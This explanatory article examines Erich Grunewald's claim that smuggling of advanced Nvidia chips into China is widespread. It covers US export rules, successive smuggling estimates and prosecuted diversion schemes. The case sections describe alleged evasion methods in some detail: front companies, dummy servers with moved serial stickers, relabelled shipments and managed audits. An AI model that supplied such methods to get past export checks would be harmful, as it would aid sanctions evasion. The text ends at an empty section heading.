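# "AI Chip Smuggling Is the Default, Not the Exception": Erich Grunewald's argument about US export enforcement

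## What does the article claim, and about which rules?

*AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* is a short policy article about the smuggling of advanced American chips into China. Its author, Erich Grunewald, is a former software engineer who studies export controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan American research nonprofit. He wrote it for the AI Policy Bulletin, an online publication on governing the most advanced AI systems. The article dates from about March 2025. IAPS's notice of it is undated, but the institute lists the notice directly before its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House dated 14 March 2025.

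Grunewald argues that the United States has to "strengthen, not weaken" its controls on chip exports if it is serious about outcompeting China in AI. He calls smuggling widespread and says eliminating it is a crucial first step. This wording comes from IAPS's two-sentence notice, which gives no figures, no causes and no remedy beyond that first step.

The thesis combines a factual claim, that smuggling is widespread, with a policy claim, that Washington should respond with stronger controls. The second does not follow from the first alone. Someone who believes that large numbers of banned chips reach China could also conclude that the controls have failed and that American companies are losing sales for no benefit. Grunewald's conclusion also requires that smuggling persists because the government enforces its rules poorly, rather than because nobody could enforce them, and that the chips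 matter a good deal to China's progress in AI.

### Why the chips matter

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. In the smuggling cases, it is nearly always a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. To train a large language model, a developer gradually adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it predicts text well. Almost all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

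A single GPU would need centuries to train a large model, so developers split the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. The cluster's speed depends on how many chips it has, how fast each one computes, and how fast the links between them carry data. The US export rules of 2022 restricted chips based on the last two of these factors.

Running finished models also takes chips, since every answer to a user requires computation. IAPS cited an estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power for this, and argued that a chip shortage would force Chinese companies to choose between research and serving customers.

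What gives Washington its leverage is that a handful of American companies lead the market for such chips, as *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for tracking chips, points out. Chinese companies make AI chips too, but Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counted only two models trained on Chinese chips among 22 notable ones developed exclusively in China. (That working paper, which the Center for a New American Security published in June 2025, is a separate and much longer work than the article.)

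### What the United States banned in 2022 and 2023

Export controls are rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. On 7 October 2022, it began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse applications.

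The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. For the first, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the threshold was 4,800. The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. It was therefore slightly over the first threshold and exactly at the second. The H100, its much faster successor, was far over both.

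Because the rules covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. It made the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold them legally in China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on H800s, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025). If that statement is true and complete, DeepSeek needed no smuggled chips for the model that raised the most doubt about the controls. Two months later, IAPS blamed DeepSeek's success on the insufficient controls of 2022 rather than on the approach the government had since adopted.

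By then BIS had closed the gap. In October 2023 it dropped the condition about links, so computing performance alone could bring a chip under control, and the A800 and H800 fell under the ban. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips, each under the limit, into an equally powerful cluster. Exporters now also needed licences to sell to more than forty further countries through which chips might pass to China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies bought the chips.

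Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. It scores only about half of the 4,800 limit, but its fast memory helps it run trained models. Nvidia could legally export it to China until the government restricted it in April 2025. When Grunewald's article appeared, the rules banned the A100, H100, A800 and H800 but still allowed the H20.

### Why the rules follow a chip after its first sale

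A Department of Justice court filing describes how the licensing system works. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods into numbered categories by their technical characteristics. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its category, the country it is going to, who will use it and for what. An exporter that needs a licence must apply before shipping, and BIS approves or refuses the application with advice from other federal agencies.

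The rules also cover re-export, the shipping of controlled goods from one foreign country to another. Without that provision, a trader in Singapore could openly buy a thousand H100s, send them to Shenzhen the next day, and break no American law. The licence requirement therefore applies to the chip itself, whoever owns it, even if the chip never enters the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California but has them made mostly in Taiwan, and BIS claims authority over such foreign-made goods when their makers rely on American technology.

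For example, under the 2023 rules, a company that builds AI chips into servers could sell a rack of H100 servers to a Malaysian data-centre company without a licence, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent. If the Malaysian company later resells the servers to a customer in Shenzhen, the resale requires a licence, even though both parties are foreign. Without one, the shipment is smuggling. It is also diversion, which means sending chips to a destination or user other than the one declared to the seller or to BIS. The Malaysian buyer may have planned the resale from the start, and may be a shell company with no real business of its own.

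The law thus covers much more than the government can monitor. *5G CATS* criticizes the controls for governing sales without verifying where the chips end up. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after the initial export. A Malaysian buyer's written promise not to resell a chip does not itself prevent resale, and the chip sends no signal when it crosses a border.

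### What does not count as smuggling

From here on, "smuggling" means moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export controls. Much of the American computing power that Chinese companies use falls outside that definition.

Chinese companies bought some of their Nvidia chips legally, including H800s sold before October 2023 and H20s sold before April 2025. They also stockpiled chips before any ban existed, since rumours of the 2022 rules gave them time to do so. An A100 in a Chinese server room is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. An H100 is much stronger evidence, because Nvidia launched it in March 2023, after the controls had come into force. The rules have also changed since Grunewald wrote, so whether a chip is contraband can depend on when it entered China. In January 2026, after an announcement that the government would take a 25 per cent fee, BIS published a licensing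 policy that allows sales to China of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100.

Chinese developers also rent computing power. A developer can pay a cloud company for time on Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model, all without any chip entering China. IAPS notes that the export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but "do not clearly reach" the same computing power when a customer rents it remotely. It reports that Chinese developers already rent enough computing power for the most advanced models.

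Even if the United States stopped every smuggler, Chinese companies could still buy whatever chips the rules allow and rent many of those the rules ban. Success against smuggling might also push more of them towards renting. Grunewald calls eliminating smuggling a *first* step, which is consistent with these limits, but the two sentences of the notice do not describe the later steps.

### Three things that "default" could mean

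The title makes a stronger claim than the word "widespread", and it is open to at least three readings.

The title could mean that more than half of the controlled chips, such as H100s, that Nvidia and its partners sell worldwide end up in China illegally. It could mean that most of China's advanced chips are smuggled, outnumbering legal purchases, old stockpiles and Chinese-made chips combined. Or it could mean that a determined Chinese buyer can normally obtain controlled chips because the authorities rarely stop the attempt.

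These claims are about different fractions, so one can be true while the others are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies sell 1,000 controlled chips in a year and smugglers try to bring 52 of them into China. The authorities seize 2 and the other 50 arrive. China also gets 200 other advanced chips legally or from its own factories. Then 5 per cent of all controlled chips reach China illegally (50 of 1,000), and smuggled chips make up 20 per cent of China's new supply (50 of 250), but 96 per cent of the chips that smugglers tried to move got through (50 of 52). Smuggling is the exception by the first two measures and the default by the third.

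The readings also require different evidence. Showing that most controlled chips are diverted would require knowing where chips are after their sale, which BIS cannot reliably find out. A claim about China's supply requires an estimate of all the advanced chips in the country, including the legal ones. Evidence that a determined buyer normally succeeds would include the price of a smuggled chip compared with a legal one, how long delivery takes, and how often the authorities intercept a shipment or punish a seller.

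Grunewald's two sentences best fit the claim about enforcement. They include no estimate of the share of the world's chips, or of China's, that is smuggled, and a practice can be "widespread" without making up most of a trade. He proposes a stronger export regime, which is the natural remedy if the current one seldom stops smugglers. "Default" also commonly means what happens when nobody intervenes, which suits this reading.

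The title is not a perfect fit, because "not the exception" suggests a comparison of frequencies. A reader who knows only the title could easily conclude that most Nvidia chips, or most of China's, are smuggled. The two sentences support neither belief, and they don't include an outright claim that a determined buyer normally succeeds. Smuggling could be widespread even if the authorities stopped half of all attempts, as long as enough people kept trying.

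IAPS took a similar view when it wrote to the White House in the same period, saying that BIS "cannot single-handedly counter smuggling". It asked for a federal task force on chip diversion, for intelligence agencies to map the smuggling networks, for a study of location verification (a technical way for a chip's owner to show roughly where the chip is) and for rewards for people who report violations. It also wanted BIS to ban the H20, which was aimed at legal sales and would have done nothing about smuggling. IAPS made these requests as an institution, so they are evidence of how Grunewald's colleagues saw the problem, not of what he proposed in the article.

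Grunewald calls smuggling "widespread", a change from his earlier work. In October 2023, he and Michael Aird wrote in IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and might grow.

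## How many chips are smuggled, and how far have the estimates moved since 2023?

Grunewald and Aird used "a limited extent" to mean hundreds of chips. Their report for IAPS gave a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 5,000 for the number of controlled AI chips reaching China in 2023. A leading AI company had tens of thousands of chips at the time, so all the smuggled chips together would not have been enough to equip one competitor.

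Grunewald and Aird also estimated how many chips could be smuggled in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state aimed for large volumes and nobody introduced new measures against smuggling. Their estimate was 5,500, with an interval of 150 to 200,000, and they saw about a 20 per cent chance of more than 25,000. Even the top of the interval was about 4 per cent of the expected world output of such chips.

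They modelled two routes. In the first, smugglers set up many shell companies in several countries, and each places small orders with Nvidia's distributors. This would bring in an estimated 1,500 chips in 2025 (10 to 190,000). In the second, smugglers run a few real cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send most of the chips on to China. This would bring in 14,000 (900 to 210,000). Cloud fronts also looked cheaper, because smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got per dollar by 3 per cent, against 20 per cent with shell companies. The overall estimate of 5,500 is well below the cloud figure, partly because the two researchers had a general sense that bulk smuggling is harder than it looks.

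Later in October 2023, Grunewald and Tim Fist published a higher estimate in a paper with the Center for a New American Security. They gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. BIS had announced its ban on the A800 and H800 between the two publications, but it is unclear how much of the difference this explains. Both figures were conditional estimates of what smugglers could do, not predictions that they would do it.

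### The evidence behind the 2025 paper

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had concluded that a concerted effort to smuggle chips was under way. Their new median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, about eleven times the 12,500 they had projected for that year in 2023. The increase reflects a change in their beliefs rather than measured growth in smuggling. In 2023 they had reasoned about what smugglers might manage, whereas in 2025 they extrapolated from deals that journalists had reported.

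They offered four lines of evidence, some stronger than others. The history of Chinese smuggling is the least useful for estimating quantities. Nikkei Asia found in customs data that American chips worth over $570 million went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million a year earlier. Traders in China were evidently willing to ignore American law, but these figures can't be used to estimate how many AI chips they bring in.

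The incentive to smuggle is easier to establish. The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip. Grunewald and Aird predicted in 2023 that this gap would grow, because the legal limits were fixed while Nvidia's chips kept improving.

The estimates rely mostly on press investigations. In 2023 reporters found dealers selling tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that could have come from old stockpiles. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times described a much larger business, mostly in the newer H100s. One broker handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, and another handled a $103 million order. Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks. The founder of a Chinese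 start-up estimated that the country held more than 100,000 H100s. Much of this reporting depends on the word of smugglers, who may exaggerate to attract customers.

The fourth line of evidence is online listings. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every seller had the average stock, the total would be about 98,400 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). But only some sellers on one platform gave a quantity, some listings were probably fake, and several dealers may have advertised the same chips. The total could also be too low, because a buyer of thousands of chips is unlikely to find them on a web forum. Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and treated it mainly as evidence that a market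 exists.

### How the simulation arrives at 140,000

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn this material into an estimate. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, and the estimate is the spread of those totals.

They estimated smuggling through shell companies by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the average sales of each. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 sellers in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Their own searches found a similar number, and they used a range of 38 to 150. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year but also described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800. They settled on a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor.

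Seventeen chips a month is 204 a year, so the average from the news reports became the bottom of the model's range. Seventy-five vendors selling 200 chips each would sell 15,000 in total. At 1,560 each, the geometric midpoint of the range, they would sell 117,000, which is fairly close to the published median. Grunewald and Fist went higher because press coverage may have missed large professional operations. They may well be right, but this is a judgement, and it multiplies the result by about eight.

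For the cloud route, they assumed one to ten front companies in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Each would order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, few enough to avoid news coverage, and divert 40 to 99 per cent of them. The total ranges from 4,000 chips a year, for one company at the lowest values, to 990,000, for ten at the highest.

The authors gave a 75 per cent chance that only the shell-company route operated on a large scale in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both shell companies and cloud fronts did, and a 5 per cent chance that their whole framework was wrong. In 2023 Grunewald had expected cloud fronts to bring in nine times as many chips as shell companies.

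The paper is inconsistent about how certain its estimate is. The summary gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. The main text says the evidence "strongly" suggests "at least 100,000", which a range starting at 10,000 cannot support. Elsewhere the paper calls a total above 100,000 "more likely than not", and this is the wording that fits its model. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a rival estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives that model's median as 136,000 and its 90 per cent interval as 17,000 to 772,000. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale) with roughly those values leaves about a 40 per cent chance that the true number was below 100,000.

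The start-up founder, the listings and the model all point to roughly 100,000. Their agreement is less reassuring because the three figures are not independent: the model's vendor count comes from the same listings and press reports.

### Epoch AI's two counts

Epoch AI estimates the total computing power of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. By Epoch's figures, an A100 is about a third as powerful as an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is about two and a half times as powerful.

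Epoch estimated the total in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting sales of smuggled chips in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold.

Epoch built a database of twelve alleged diversions, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers that Epoch counts as about 80,000 chips. In the other, Nvidia could not at first find 50,000 chips it had expected to see at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The five deals that journalists traced from the supply chain to the Chinese market involved only about 9,300 chips.

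Epoch then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The increase is larger and less certain. Epoch guessed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this guess. If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China, the full total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Epoch's median estimate from the count of diversions is 530,000.

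For its count based on sales, Epoch used Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and the sales of each. It raised the ceiling on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had restricted the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of chips. It also added an allowance for companies that arrange smuggling without a dealer. The median of this count is 700,000.

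The two medians are close, but both intervals are so wide that they were likely to overlap. The sales count is also not an independent check on Grunewald and Fist's estimate, because it relies on their most uncertain assumption. The count of diversions is a better check, though it depends heavily on two disputed cases.

The estimates rose from 140,000 to 660,000 within a year, mostly because the later figure covers a longer period and uses a different unit. Epoch converted the earlier work so that the figures could be compared. It also included an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who had started from Grunewald and Fist's number for 2024.

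| Year | Estimate | Chips, median (90% interval) | H100-equivalents, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

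Measured in chips, Epoch's median for 2024 is only about a quarter higher than Grunewald and Fist's. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were old A100s. From 2024 to 2025, Epoch's median rose by two-thirds in chips but tripled in computing power, as smugglers moved to Blackwell chips.

Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is about fifty times the 5,500 chips that Grunewald and Aird expected in 2023 from a determined smuggling effort, and it lies above the top of their 95 per cent interval.

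Later writers sometimes repeat these numbers without saying where they come from. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is very close to Epoch's 466,000 for the same two years, so it shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation.

### What trade and procurement records confirm

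Records of specific purchases and shipments account for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a study by an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, those shipments held perhaps 270 to 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's total.

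C4ADS says its counts are almost certainly too low, since it included only chips explicitly named in the documents, and its university figures cover just six months. Smugglers also have reason to keep "Nvidia" off their paperwork, and some relabelled their shipments as tea or toys. The study is good evidence that restricted chips still reach buyers with ties to the Chinese government, but it offers little help in choosing between estimates of 100,000 and a million smuggled chips.

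Aggregate trade statistics come closer to the large estimates. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per chip in Epoch's entry for Super Micro, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Such a gap would be expected if smugglers lied to Malaysian customs but had no need to lie in China, where selling the chips is legal. There are also innocent explanations, since two countries' statistics often disagree when goods pass through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, this evidence doesn't depend on vendor counts or smugglers' claims.

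### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has long disputed that many chips are smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The company has also said that it insists on its partners obeying the rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

Grunewald and Fist answer that the people who could find such evidence are either not looking or unable to. Sellers avoid criminal liability as long as they do not wilfully break the rules, which gives them a reason not to ask who ends up with their chips. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers traced Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the hardware, and nobody in China plays a similar role. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the lack of detailed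 records is compatible with large-scale smuggling, not that the smuggling took place.

The denials affect the estimates most directly in the case of Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If both companies are right, the total in Epoch's database falls by about 111,000 H100-equivalents, to 171,000.

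Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that BIS found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, and that Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in 2025. According to the same account, smuggled chips sell in China for several times the normal price, whereas reporters found small mark-ups in 2024.

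The largest and newest allegation comes from The Information, which reported, citing two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Bloomberg separately found evidence of a network of Chinese smuggling companies centred on her (recounted in Moon, 2026, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). Grunewald notes that nobody has established how far the 240,000 chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Adding them to Epoch's database would therefore risk counting some chips twice.

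Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet reached a verdict, according to Fortune (2026). The indictment identifies only $510 million worth of the alleged scheme's $2.5 billion in servers as having reached China. Epoch partly allowed for such doubts by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips.

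### How much of China's computing power is at stake

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. They estimated the share for running finished models at 1 to 30 per cent, with a median of 6. The rest came from about a million legal H20s and from Huawei's Ascend chips. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* credited Grunewald with a higher estimate, that smuggled chips made up between one-tenth (the median in his estimate with Fist) and one-half of China's training capacity that year.

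Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 35 per cent of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. The rest, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, came from legal imports and China's own factories. The low end of Epoch's interval gives a share of about 19 per cent and the high end 57 per cent. Grunewald's November 2026 essay gives a higher figure, "almost half", but it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

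People disagree about whether smuggling on this scale defeats the controls. Many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist replied that DeepSeek's H800s were only 10 to 30 per cent slower than the chips its foreign rivals used, and that it would have built better models with better chips. DeepSeek's founder had himself complained in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Grunewald and Fist think smuggling significantly undermines the controls, but that the controls still significantly constrain Chinese companies.

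Epoch's figures put smuggled chips at a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's. China therefore held roughly 9 per cent of the world's total, and would have held about 6 per cent without them. Smuggling increased China's computing power by about half but still left it far behind. This calculation leaves out rented capacity and assumes that Chinese companies would not have used other chips in place of the smuggled ones.

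National totals may also be the wrong measure, since a few companies train the leading models. The smuggled total is about as much computing power as xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the end of 2025. It could support a serious competitor if one or two Chinese developers held it, but not if the chips were scattered among universities and small cloud companies. The estimates do not break the total down by owner, and evidence about particular developers is thin and contested. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, but Moonshot disputes the filings.

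## How did the prosecuted schemes get past the sellers' checks?

A few large companies make and sell almost all advanced American AI chips, yet they can still lose track of tens of thousands of them. Criminal cases give the most detailed account of how this happens, but most of the accused have not stood trial, so the account is largely what prosecutors believe happened.

### Who checks whom

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. The server makers sell these machines directly to large customers, or to distributors that supply smaller resellers. The company that will run the machines is called the end user.

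Before a sale, a seller confirms that the buyer exists, looks for its name on the government's lists of barred companies, and asks for a signed statement of who will use the goods and where. These checks normally cover only the seller's direct customer, because the seller has no contract with anyone further down the chain. A reseller also has a commercial reason to hide its customers' names from its distributor, which might otherwise sell to them directly. Nobody earns anything by tracing a server after delivery. If a reseller lies about who will use the goods, the distributor, the server maker and Nvidia can each still say truthfully that they checked their own customer and hold the signed forms.

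EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The shipments needed no licence at the time, so no official had to approve them, and their paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States.

### What a seller must know to break the law

BIS can fine a company for exporting a controlled chip to China without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the larger of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. An illegal export of $10 million worth of servers could bring a fine of up to $20 million.

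This strict standard is hard to apply to a server maker whose own shipment went to Malaysia and needed no licence. Its liability depends mainly on "knowledge". The regulations forbid a company to sell an item when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which BIS can infer if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. A seller that asked routine questions and received plausible answers is probably not liable, unless it ignored a warning sign such as a "Thai" customer whose emails all came from Shenzhen.

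For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning they knew the conduct was unlawful. Because carelessness is not enough, sellers have an incentive not to ask questions, as Grunewald and Fist described.

In November 2026, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Attorney General in a letter to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised the letter. The letter does not establish what Nvidia knew.

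### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the servers' manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people.

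Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro delivered them through Taiwan, and Company-1 allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and as Company-1's purchases grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. If so, the company's controls failed partly because a co-founder and board member wanted the sales that the compliance team was trying to stop.

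The audits also relied on evidence the suspects could control. Prosecutors say Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. EconoTimes, also citing the indictment, reports that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

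In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. At eight chips a server and the average price implied by Epoch's count for this case, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $530 million. That is close to the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, although they do not say the replicas were of those servers.

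The auditors could not detect a replica with the right label by counting boxes and reading serial numbers. They would have learned more by choosing some servers at random and having them run a calculation.

The Commerce Department inspected the same dummies in December 2025. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing them the day before, using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer during the inspection. The charges came three months later, so the government was fooled only briefly, if at all.

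Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal that requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

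The plea establishes Sun's guilt but not Liaw's or Chang's, and it does not prove that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the three accused men deceived it and has cut ties with them. In August, the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Fortune notes that Super Micro had violated export controls once before.

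### Buyers inside the United States

In several other cases, the seller's customer was an American company. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the manufacturer may see only an ordinary domestic order. Whoever later ships the goods abroad must obtain a licence.

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over ALX Solutions, a small Californian company that had bought 205 H100s. The prosecutors say it was a front that named customers in Singapore and Japan while Chinese companies paid for the chips. A seller that checked only ALX would have found a registered American business.

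The alleged front in a Florida case was a less convincing buyer of Nvidia chips: Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a real-estate deal. Asking why an estate agency needed AI chips should have stopped the sale, but the supplier was allegedly part of the conspiracy. Fortune (2025) reports that Brian Raymond supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. He is one of the four people named in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

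Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025 as part of Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation that prosecutors made public that December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes this as smuggling chips worth at least $160 million, but the total includes attempted exports.

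A check on payments might have revealed where the money for one of Hao Global's orders came from. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports from court documents that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. Other companies' regulatory filings describe Fortune Global as a subsidiary of Shengda. Lenovo could see Hsu's payment, but not necessarily the source of his money.

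Prosecutors also allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a Houston warehouse with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. Relabelling deceives customs officers rather than the seller, who has finished its checks by then. The charges against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, are separate from Hsu's plea.

In the newest large American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that EarthMade allegedly routed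 servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents about who would use them. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies normally charge to move servers and have little reason to pay for them, so these payments were also a warning sign that appeared only further down the supply chain than the first sale.

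### False declarations in Asia

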